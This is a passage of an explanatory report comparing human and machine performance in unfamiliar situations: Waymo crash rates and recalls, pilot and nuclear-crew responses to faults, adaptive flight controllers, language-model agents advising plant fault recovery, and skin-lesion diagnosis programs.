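The human baseline is the average crash rate of everyone driving on those roads, including drunk and distracted drivers. Alert, sober drivers presumably crash less often, but their rate is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The average driver is also a lower standard than the competent driver in the UN rules. Waymo's cars can request help from remote staff in confusing scenes, so their crash rate reflects the software and the staff together.

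### Results at 57 million and 271 million miles

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, reported peer-reviewed results for 11 types of crash over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The largest reduction came from collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes that set off an airbag (76% to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles or a single vehicle were also significantly rarer. No type was significantly more common, although a moderate increase in the rarest types could have gone undetected.

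Waymo's safety page now covers 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. The table shows some of its results, with the totals worked out from its published rates and differences.

| Crashes up to June 2026 | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
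| Injury, one vehicle behind another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so some of these were presumably other drivers running into the back of a taxi. Estimates based on smaller counts are less certain: with seven pedestrian crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 84% to 97%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its taxis haven't driven far enough for a difference to be detectable.

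Waymo produced these figures using a method its own researchers developed. But the crash counts come from federally required reports, and Waymo publishes its data so that outsiders can repeat the calculation.

Insurance claims provide a partial check, because they don't depend on whether anybody called the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies, which Waymo summarises. Over 3.8 million miles in the first study, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. Over 25 million miles in the second, they had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Compared only with people driving recent cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the gap. Three of the first study's six authors also co-wrote Waymo's crash comparisons, so this check uses different data but isn't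 fully independent.

The exact percentages could be wrong. But errors in the matching would have to inflate the human rate more than fivefold to account for the whole difference in injury crashes, and none of the known problems is nearly that large.

### Dawn, dusk and turning

In an earlier study, *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024), Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding looked for conditions in which automated cars do worse. They compared 2,100 crashes of vehicles that had automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. In their model, automated cars had lower odds of a crash than human-driven cars in most circumstances, but 5.25 times the odds at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times the odds during turns.

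These ratios are easy to misread because they come from crashes alone, without the miles that each kind of car drove in each condition. Suppose people have 100 crashes over some distance, five of them at dusk, and a machine has 20 over the same distance, also with five at dusk. The two are equally safe at dusk, and the machine is much safer the rest of the time. But the odds that a crash happened at dusk are 5 to 15 for the machine and 5 to 95 for people, a ratio of 6.3. A reader could wrongly conclude that the machine is six times as dangerous at dusk.

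The crashes also happened before Waymo had driven most of its driverless miles. Later results suggest the opposite about turns, since many turns happen at intersections, where Waymo's advantage is largest. The result for dawn and dusk is harder to check, because Waymo's comparison doesn't separate crashes by time of day.

### What an average can hide

A machine can be much safer than people overall and much more dangerous in rare scenes. If a fraction $q$ of all miles involves unusual scenes, the average crash rate is

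$$R = (1-q)\,r_o + q\,r_u$$

where $r_o$ is the rate in ordinary scenes and $r_u$ the rate in unusual ones. Suppose unusual scenes fill one mile in a thousand. People have four injury crashes per million miles in both kinds of scene, while the machine has 0.6 in ordinary scenes and 80 in unusual ones. The machine's average is then $0.999 \times 0.6 + 0.001 \times 80$, or about 0.68. That is 83% lower than people's, although the machine is 20 times as dangerous as they are in unusual scenes.

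| Injury crashes per 100 million miles | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes (99.9 million miles) | 400 | 60 |
| Unusual scenes (0.1 million miles) | 0.4 | 8 |

A person who took over in every unusual scene and no others, and drove as well as usual, would prevent about 7.6 of the machine's 68 crashes. But each million ordinary miles the person drives because of false alarms adds 3.4 crashes. If false alarms put the person in control for more than about 2% of ordinary driving, the handovers add more crashes than they prevent. This estimate doesn't count the time a driver needs to become aware of the road again after taking over.

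The published averages are consistent with a much larger disadvantage than the one in this example. If all of Waymo's injury crashes had happened in a thousandth of its miles, its rate in those miles would be about 670 per million, or nearly 180 times the human average. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the average can't rule it out, so the evidence has to come from studying unusual scenes directly.

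### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week by then, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

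Waymo described the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had identified the buses and had stopped or begun to stop. But Waymo had designed them not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this and no collisions. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received new software by 17 November.

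In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. He added that high standards also meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

The incidents continued after the fix, and school officials in Austin pointed to at least three (The Washington Times, 2025). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but the Austin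 school district documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Most incidents came after the fix, which shows that the fix was incomplete but not that it achieved nothing. The first known incident was on 22 September 2025, only eight weeks before Waymo finished updating the cars, and about 24 school weeks then remained before the summer. Even if the fix had halved the number of incidents per week, most would still have come after it.

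NHTSA opened a separate investigation after a Waymo struck and injured a child near an elementary school on 23 January 2026.

### Floods, closed lanes and police signals

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. The recall Waymo filed in May covers 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo first limited where and when the cars could drive by changing their maps and keeping them off faster roads when the weather made flooding likely. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall.

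Closed freeway lanes have caused the most trouble. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the roadworks or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. It stopped freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

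The Associated Press reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that three Waymos entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. Around the same time, another Waymo tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

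California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The DMV said the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before the ban ends (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions at the Route 101 site. It also stopped freeway driving elsewhere to evaluate the cars' performance, but plans to keep testing with a trained specialist in the car. Its taxis had been able to use freeways in five operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

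Later in November, Waymo issued two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, for which Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury, but eleven incidents are too few for that to be reassuring.

The other recall covers intersections where a person directs traffic, which changes the usual rules. Waymo's cars didn't always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the cars already had a software update for this fault when the recall became public, but the closed-lane fault still had no permanent remedy.

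The number of vehicles differs between recalls because the fleet grew and because some faults affect only certain cars.

| Recall | Vehicles | Known incidents when Waymo filed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 |
| Freeway construction zones, July 2026 | 3,871 | 13 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 |

One press report gave 3,871 for the November recalls, but that is the figure in the July filing, so the reporter may have confused the two figures. Rivers takes 4,488 from the November recall documents.

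In several of these incidents, the cars detected the hazard but responded wrongly. They stopped for the bus but then set off again, or detected the flood but only slowed down. Better cameras wouldn't prevent these errors, because the software has to determine which consideration matters most when two conflict, such as keeping out of a bus's way and waiting for children to cross.

The errors also came in groups, with seven cars making the same one on 18 May. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a scene, the next may too, whereas a human driver's lapse doesn't directly affect anybody else's driving. An engineer can in principle correct the whole fleet at once, but the cars went on passing buses and entering closed lanes after software fixes for both faults, much as KataGo kept losing to new versions of the ring attack after retraining.

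The average crash rates on Waymo's safety page exclude freeways, where many of these incidents happened, so the 95% reduction in serious crashes shown there is no evidence against California's ban.

### How people do in the same scenes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, described how a Waymo and human drivers responded to the same school bus in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, the bus had stopped in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus from behind. The Waymo sent a query to a remote helper in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth car drove past, and the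 helper answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus, a car behind it did the same, and there was no crash.

Six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and only one was a Waymo. The Waymo had correctly stopped, but its human fallback, a person more than a thousand miles away, gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB chose this incident because it involved a Waymo, so we can't use it to estimate how often people or machines pass buses illegally.

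People illegally pass school buses very often. The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services asks school bus drivers to count illegal passings on one day each year. From these counts, it has recently estimated roughly 40 million illegal passings per school year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about 12 passings per million miles. Waymo received its 12 citations over about seven weeks, while driving roughly two million miles a week, or slightly less than one citation per million miles.

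This comparison is very rough. The bus drivers counted every illegal passing they saw, but the Waymo figure includes only those that led to a citation. Human mileage also includes freeways and country roads with few stopped buses, while Waymo drives mostly in cities. To match the national rate, Waymo would have had to pass about 15 buses illegally for every citation, which seems unlikely but not impossible. The comparison doesn't support the idea that people are better than Waymo at stopping for school buses. Waymo says it looked at human rates of illegal passing before deciding on the 2025 recall.

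Waymo's cars and human drivers can't be compared even roughly in work zones. Federal records include roughly 100,000 crashes and 900 deaths a year in American work zones, but not cases where a driver enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything. All of Waymo's closed-lane incidents in October and November were cases like this. Waymo also hasn't said how many closed lanes its cars encountered and handled correctly.

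People misjudge floods too. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention say that more than half of flood drownings in the US happen when somebody drives into dangerous water. Those deaths don't show how often drivers make this mistake, because nobody counts the drivers who turn back.

A human advantage seems most plausible in responding to police signals. Rivers writes that people stop "pretty reliably" when an officer tells them to. There seems to be no national count of drivers who fail to stop, so this is an impression, though a reasonable one. Most adults have understood a raised hand since childhood, so the signal is familiar even on a road they have never driven.

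A fairer test would compare human drivers and Waymos around the same buses. Austin's school buses already have cameras that photograph any vehicle that fails to stop. If the cameras also counted the vehicles that did stop, the district could calculate how often people and Waymos pass a stopped bus on the same streets.

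## Operators, pilots and automatic controllers facing unfamiliar faults

A fault in an aircraft or industrial plant may change how the controls respond, and somebody may have to work out why. People adjust to changed controls within seconds, sometimes without noticing, but they can take half an hour to find the cause of an unfamiliar fault.

### How quickly people adapt to changed controls

In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers studied this adjustment by asking people to use a stick to cancel a constantly changing error shown on a display. In *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (1965), McRuer, Graham and colleagues sought a mathematical description of pilots that aircraft designers could use. The "enormously adaptive nature" of pilots made this difficult, because a pilot handles each aircraft differently.

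Duane McRuer's solution, the crossover model, describes the person and the vehicle together. People compensate for the way the vehicle responds, so the combination behaves much the same whatever the vehicle. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out the pattern:

| What the stick controls | How the person responds, after a short delay |
|---|---|
| The vehicle's position | Smooths out their corrections |
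| Its speed | Corrects in proportion to the error |
| Its acceleration | Anticipates, by reacting to how fast the error is changing |

The software company MathWorks gives the model in its standard form:

$$Y_p\,Y_c = \frac{\omega_c\,e^{-\tau s}}{s}$$

Here $Y_p$ describes the person's response and $Y_c$ the vehicle's. The delay $\tau$ comes from the person's nerves and muscles, and the crossover frequency $\omega_c$ measures how strongly the pair corrects an error. Dividing by $s$ denotes an integrator, a system whose output builds up at a rate set by its input. The person and vehicle together reduce an error at a speed proportional to its size a moment earlier. If $\omega_c$ is 3 per second and the nose is 2 degrees off target, the nose starts to move back at 6 degrees per second and slows as it gets closer. The formula holds only near the crossover frequency and doesn't describe the response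 to a sudden jump.

The delay limits how strongly anyone can correct. If $\omega_c\tau$ is more than $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, the corrections arrive so late that they make the error grow. Suppose $\omega_c$ is 3 per second and the delay is 0.3 seconds, so the product is 0.9. If a fault doubles the aircraft's response to the stick and the pilot keeps flying the same way, the product rises to 1.8 and the aircraft swings more and more widely. The pilot can prevent this by halving the stick movements, but must do so within a few swings.

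Laurence Young and colleagues tested how fast people adapt when the controls change suddenly during a tracking task. *Predicting Human Control Adaptation from Statistical Variations in Tracking Error* (van Ham, Pool and Mulder, 2022) cites the 1964 report by Young's group for the finding that people generally adapt fully within two to five seconds. People at first carry on as if nothing had changed, then make large, abrupt corrections before they settle into a new way of controlling the vehicle.

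Van Ham and colleagues asked six skilled participants to keep the nose of a simulated aircraft at a target angle. Partway through each run, the stick changed from controlling roughly how fast the nose moved to controlling roughly how fast it accelerated. Participants pressed a button when they noticed. The median delay was 6.6 seconds, but in some runs it was more than 40. Nobody lost control in those slow runs, and the participants' stick movements had often changed well before they pressed the button, which suggests that they adapted before they noticed the change.

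Participants usually pressed the button after the error, or its rate of change, had gone well outside the normal range. The best threshold was 3.9 times the usual standard deviation, which gave a false early detection in 9.4% of runs and missed the participant's detection in 11.5%. If people do detect faults this way, they should find them harder to notice in turbulence, when errors are already large.

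The participants had practised with both kinds of control and knew a change was coming. The experiment therefore measured how fast people switch between two familiar ways of controlling an aircraft, which is easier than learning one they have never used.

### Automatic controllers in damaged aircraft and strong winds

van Ham and colleagues call people "still unsurpassed" at adapting their control. Engineers have been trying to match them for more than 60 years with adaptive controllers, which measure how the aircraft is responding and adjust their own settings. One of these contributed to the loss of an X-15 rocket plane and its pilot, Michael Adams, in 1967. The controller began to oscillate during a dive, and the oscillation prevented a recovery.

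Later controllers did better. In tests for the US defence research agency DARPA around 2008, a controller from Rockwell Collins landed a small unmanned model of an F/A-18 fighter that had lost more than half of one wing in flight. Researchers in Zurich kept a four-rotor drone flying after one rotor had stopped, even though this makes the drone spin rapidly. In 2022 a drone from the California Institute of Technology learned from 12 minutes of flight data how wind affected it. It then followed its course accurately in winds of up to 12 metres per second, stronger than any in its training.

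These demonstrations didn't include human pilots flying with the same damage or in the same wind. They are also several years old. The racing drones of 2025 and 2026 suggest that learned flight control has improved since, but racing doesn't test what happens when part of the drone breaks.

Aircraft that have lost all their normal controls allow a closer comparison. In 1989 the crew of United Airlines Flight 232 lost the hydraulic pressure that moved the control surfaces of their DC-10. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and most of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing. NASA then built a computer controller that used the same method, and in 1995 it landed an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, with engine thrust alone. In simulators, pilots who worked the throttles by hand could rarely land such an aircraft safely on a runway, while pilots with NASA's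 system usually could.

The computer was much better at steering with the engines, but the crew had found a way to use them when no procedure covered the fault. Once people have solved a problem, engineers can often automate the solution. That fault is then no longer unfamiliar to the machine, and later crews will have to improvise for different ones.

An adaptive controller can also make things harder for the person who takes over from it. In several flight tests, human pilots and adaptive controllers have interacted badly, perhaps partly because each keeps adjusting to the other. An adaptive controller may also hide how poorly a damaged aircraft handles until it can no longer compensate, just as Bainbridge feared that automatic controllers would hide slow leaks in process plants.

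### When no rule fits the fault

In 1983 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained why diagnosis is so much slower than steering by distinguishing three levels at which people control a system. At the skill level, they use practised movements with little conscious thought, as a pilot does when holding an altitude. At the rule level, they recognise a situation and apply a learned rule or written procedure, such as the checklist for an engine fire. At the knowledge level, no rule fits, so they have to reason from their understanding of how the system works, decide what they want to achieve, and compare plans before they act.

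An unfamiliar fault pushes people to the knowledge level because it matches nothing they have practised. They can keep only a few things in mind at once, and their reasoning is only as good as their understanding of the plant. If the first symptoms resemble something they know, they may not realise the fault is unfamiliar and may confidently apply the wrong rule.

Research from the Halden Reactor Project, an international programme in Norway, supports part of this account. In *Crew Situation Awareness, Diagnoses, and Performance*, eight crews of nuclear operators worked through five simulated disturbances. Preliminary results showed that the crews understood the state of the plant significantly better when rules covered the problem than when they had to reason it out.

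But people don't always need a deep theory to find a new fault. A report for NKA, the Nordic committee on atomic energy, describes studies of professional fault-finders in electronic maintenance, petrochemical plants and aviation. The most skilled used effective search methods that didn't depend on formal theoretical knowledge of the system. For example, someone can swap two identical parts to see whether the fault moves with one of them, without knowing how the part works. Methods like this may work on a fault nobody has seen before.

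### How likely are people to fail?

Engineers who estimate the risk of a nuclear accident have to include human errors as well as broken pumps, so they need probabilities for both. One way to get them is HEART, which the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s. An analyst using HEART starts from the type of task:

| Type of task | Chance of error | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 55% | 35–97% |
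| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 16% | 12–28% |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid | 2% | 0.7–4.5% |
| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.3% | 0.08–0.7% |

The analyst then adjusts the figure for conditions that make errors more likely:

$$P = P_0 \prod_i \left[(E_i - 1)A_i + 1\right]$$

$P_0$ is the starting probability, $E_i$ is the most that condition $i$ can multiply it by, and $A_i$ is the analyst's judgment, between 0 and 1, of how strongly the condition applies. An important but rare or novel situation has one of the largest multipliers, at 17. If it applies fully to the last task in the table, the chance of error rises from 0.3% to 5.1%, or to 2.7% if the analyst thinks it applies half as strongly.

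These probabilities are rough estimates. Williams based them on published research about human performance, much of it from settings unlike a control room. The result also depends on how the analyst classifies the task and judges each condition. People probably do fail much more often at unfamiliar tasks than at routine ones, but 55% is better read as "very often" than as a measurement.

Such figures are hard to check because trained crews seldom fail. Dang, Bye and colleagues explain in *An Empirical Study of HRA Methods* that simulator sessions with a realistic number of crews usually produce too few failures to calculate a probability. Researchers could make the scenarios harder until many crews failed, but the simulated accidents would then tend to require extremely unlikely combinations of events.

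### Nuclear crews and a hidden leak

Dang and colleagues described the plan for what became the best-known test of these methods. In late 2006, 14 crews from a nuclear power plant came to Halden's simulator. Each crew had three licensed operators, and those who reported their experience had worked at the plant for an average of 21 years. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, published detailed results for a simulated tube rupture in a steam generator.

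In this type of plant, water heated by the reactor flows through thin tubes in several steam generators and boils separate, clean water around the tubes. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean water. The crew has to identify the damaged steam generator and isolate it before too much radioactivity escapes.

The standard version of the fault set off radiation alarms almost at once. In the complicated version, a large steam pipe broke at nearly the same time, the reactor shut down automatically, and the remaining radiation indicators failed. The broken pipe was obvious and could account for much of what the crews saw, and the usual sign of the other fault was missing.

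| Isolating the damaged steam generator | Standard | Complicated |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 16 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Fastest and slowest crews | 10 and 22 minutes | 20 and 45 minutes |
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Crews counted as failing | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |

Failing here meant working more slowly than the trainers expected. Every crew found and isolated the right steam generator in the end. (A second crew exceeded the limit in the standard version, but the researchers excused it because it had begun with a different procedure that was also correct.)

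Most crews in the complicated version worked out that there was a rupture from the instruments, mainly because the water level in one steam generator kept rising, rather than by following the conditions in their written procedures. This reasoning at Rasmussen's knowledge level worked, but it added about 11 minutes. Most crews said they had trained for all of the events, though not in this combination, so HEART's category of a totally unfamiliar task hardly fits this rare combination of familiar parts.

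With so few crews, the failure rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 0.2% to 34% for one failure in 14, and 23% to 77% for seven in 14.

Later in the complicated version, the crews opened a relief valve to lower the pressure and then ordered it to close, but it stayed slightly open. Seven crews had an indicator that correctly showed the valve as open, and all of them ordered a backup valve to close within three minutes, after 50 seconds on average. The other seven had an indicator that wrongly showed the valve as closed, and none of them did so within the five minutes allowed. One took almost six minutes, three took between 18 and 33 minutes, and three never did it.

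The only difference in the design was one false reading, so this is unusually clean evidence of how people handle a misleading instrument. At first, the pressure was a poor clue to the leak because it was rising or steady for most of the misled crews, as their procedure required. Clearer signs appeared later, but three crews never acted on them. Operators at Three Mile Island had faced a similar problem in 1979, when a relief valve stuck open while a light suggested that it had closed.

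Following the written procedure could cause problems too. During the standard rupture, it called for cooling the reactor by releasing steam at the maximum rate. Four crews that did so triggered an automatic protection system, which shut off the steam route they were using. Three of them didn't immediately recognise what had happened and lost time. The operators knew from training that they should release steam carefully, but the procedure had no warning at that step.

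All 14 crews were awake, in charge from the start and aware that they were in an experiment about emergencies. Real crews might be slower to suspect a serious fault, but they would also have more colleagues to help them.

### Pilots and emergencies they did not expect

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly, but they often know which one is coming. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes research by Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. In a study published in 2013, they tested 18 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with three emergencies: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Nearly all the pilots responded correctly and in much the same way when the emergencies came as they had in training, but their responses varied widely when the emergencies were unexpected, and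 some pilots were slow or did the wrong thing.

*The Effect of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) examines how pilots recover from a stall, when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Twenty airline pilots first practised with predictable stalls. Later, each had to recover from one stall they expected and one they didn't. They had significantly more difficulty following parts of the recommended recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

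The pilots in these experiments were familiar with the faults, and only the timing or circumstances were unfamiliar. Every pilot knew a rule for handling a stall but first had to recognise that it applied. If surprise makes people worse at handling emergencies they have practised, it is unlikely to help them with new ones. According to a report for the European aviation regulator, EASA, startled pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

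Some of this comes from training, which airlines can change. Pilots who train in unpredictable and varied simulator sessions cope better with an unexpected situation afterwards than pilots who train in a fixed order. That gives some hope for people as a fallback, but it also means their performance depends on how recently and how well they have trained. A machine doesn't get startled, but it may fail to detect the emergency or switch itself off.

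### Two flights

On 4 November 2010, an engine of Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, broke apart a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and damaged fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. The aircraft's computers produced dozens of fault messages, each with its own checklist, and the crew took about 50 minutes to work through them. The pilots didn't follow every instruction. For example, they decided against moving fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, because they weren't sure which parts of the damaged fuel system they could trust. They also tested how the aircraft handled before they tried to land. The aircraft stopped on the runway nearly two hours after take-off, and none of the 469 people on board was hurt.

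Air France Flight 447 had a much simpler fault. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected because the speed readings no longer agreed. The readings were wrong for less than a minute, and holding the usual angle and engine power would have kept the aircraft flying. Instead, one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

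The Qantas crew had more damage to handle but also more time and more help. The cockpit held five pilots instead of the usual two, including two captains who were there to assess others. Their aircraft stayed controllable while they worked. On the Air France flight, two pilots had to take over suddenly at night while their captain was resting, and within about a minute the aircraft was in a condition that neither had practised at high altitude. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people solve problems well when they aren't short of time.

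Automation was at fault in the second accident too. The autopilot could not work with bad speed readings, so control passed to the crew. The computers also stopped the stall warning whenever the measured speed became too low to be treated as valid. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again.

Lack of practice at flying by hand may also have contributed, although *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and Recker, 2014) found that the mental skills involved fade more than the physical ones.

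### Why accident records miss successes

Before Air France 447, other Airbus crews had lost their speed readings while cruising and kept control of the aircraft. French investigators reviewed at least a dozen such cases. Few people outside aviation have heard of those flights because they had no serious consequences.

Flight crews commonly handle malfunctions without an accident. In 2013 a working group of US regulators, airlines and manufacturers examined reports from observers who sit in the cockpit during ordinary flights. Crews had to deal with an aircraft malfunction on about a fifth of the flights. At that rate, an airline with 1,000 flights a day would have malfunctions on about 200 of them, and almost none would appear in an accident report.

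The commonly quoted figure that human error contributes to 70% or 80% of air accidents doesn't show how reliable pilots are. Suppose crews face a million malfunctions and mishandle one in every 100,000, causing ten accidents. If another two accidents have purely mechanical causes, crews have contributed to 83% of the accidents despite handling 99.999% of the malfunctions correctly. Hollnagel is right to criticize accident counts on this point.

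But most of these malfunctions were presumably minor. Crews could handle them with a checklist or a backup system, and many of the flights might have been fine if the crew had done nothing. So the figure of one flight in five is not evidence that pilots regularly improvise solutions to new faults, and it doesn't show whether an automatic system would have handled the same malfunctions as well.

Machines may also prevent accidents without leaving much public record, as when a flight computer limits a pilot's dangerous command or a ground-collision avoidance system pulls a fighter out of a dive. Accident reports omit these successes as well as people's, so they can't show whether people or machines are more reliable.

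### Plant operators and language models

A direct comparison would give a crew and a machine the same unfamiliar fault, the same instruments and the same time. Such comparisons seem to be extremely rare for industrial plants. Recent work mostly compares one AI model or harness with another, or with doing nothing.

Learned controllers have taken over some routine plant work. In 2022 a controller from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, after learning by trial and error in simulation. Operators had previously adjusted the column's valves by hand, because conventional automation couldn't control it well enough. The run showed that the controller could handle ordinary disturbances such as changes in the weather, but not whether it could handle an unfamiliar fault.

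Process plants still rely heavily on operators to recover from faults, especially faults that fall outside the logic engineers have programmed, according to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes letting a language model suggest what to do while separate software checks each suggestion before it reaches the plant.

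*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested this idea on a simulated plant that makes acetone. It used 20 scenarios built from ten faults, such as a failed pump, a leaking drum or a pressure sensor that reads too low. Some scenarios combined two or three faults. The language models could start spare pumps or change the plant's targets, but could not override its safety systems. Without intervention, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

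In the main comparison, three of the four models reduced the number of stops to between five and eight, even when no software checked their suggestions. The checks made little consistent difference to these three models. They made more difference to the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, which had 13 stops without checks, seven with the best kind of check, and 15 when it was asked to review its own suggestions.

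Single pump failures were usually easy, since the remedy was to start the spare pump. Slow leaks were much harder. In one earlier run, the model GPT-5 nano responded to a leaking drum by lowering the target for the liquid level, which drew out more liquid. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes when no model intervened. When another program first simulated the effects of each suggestion, the system instead reduced throughput and kept the plant running until the leak ended.

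In four scenarios the condenser lost cooling, and no single permitted action could keep the plant within its safety limits. A person limited to one of those actions would also have failed, unless deciding to shut down in a controlled way counted as success.

The simulation paused while a model computed a decision, which made the task much easier. GPT-5 nano took between 8 seconds and two minutes per decision, depending on the checks. The fastest fault shut the plant down about seven minutes after it began. Mistral 7B took nearly seven minutes with the slowest check, so in a running plant its decision would have come at about the same time as the shutdown.

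The program that simulated the consequences was also an exact copy of the plant, whereas real plants differ from their simulations, particularly after something breaks in an unexpected way. Although the ten faults may have been new to the models, the designers knew all of them when they chose which actions and background information the models would have.

However, the models were small and cheap, and running GPT-5 nano through 100 scenarios cost $1.58. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, and in ARC-AGI-3 they worked out unfamiliar rules at least as efficiently as people. They would probably do better in these scenarios, although a damaged plant is harder to learn than those games.

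Vyas and Mercangöz compared the models with a baseline of no intervention rather than with human operators. An experienced operator might have prevented as many stops or more, since starting a spare pump is routine work. The results don't show whether the models performed as well as a trained crew.

Halden's complicated tube rupture scenario would be a good direct test for comparing people with machines. Fourteen licensed crews have already run it, providing a human baseline. A current model could work in real time from the same instruments and procedures, and half of its attempts could include the false reading that misled seven crews.

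## Medical diagnosis with unfamiliar patients, equipment and cases

Researchers have compared people and machines directly far more often in medicine than in industrial plants, because a doctor and a program can look at the same scan. But many studies of programs at new hospitals test only the program. If its accuracy falls by 15 points there, the new cases may be harder for doctors too. The most useful studies also had clinicians diagnose the same unfamiliar cases. Most of these asked for one answer from fixed information, so they test judgement but not the ability to act, see the result and adjust.

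### Skin photographs from unfamiliar clinics

In 2018 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which collects magnified photographs of skin lesions, held a contest for diagnostic programs. Entrants trained their programs on about 10,000 photographs, then had them sort another 1,511 into seven categories, such as melanoma and harmless moles. People from 63 countries, more than half of them dermatologists, diagnosed random batches of 30 of those 1,511 photographs. The best three programs averaged 25.4 correct answers out of 30, while 27 experts with more than ten years' experience averaged 18.8.

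Some of the photographs came from sources that had supplied no training images. The experts trailed the top programs by only 3.6% on these photographs, compared with 11.4% on those from familiar sources. A patient at one of the new clinics would still have done slightly better with one of the top programs, as long as the lesion belonged to one of the seven categories.

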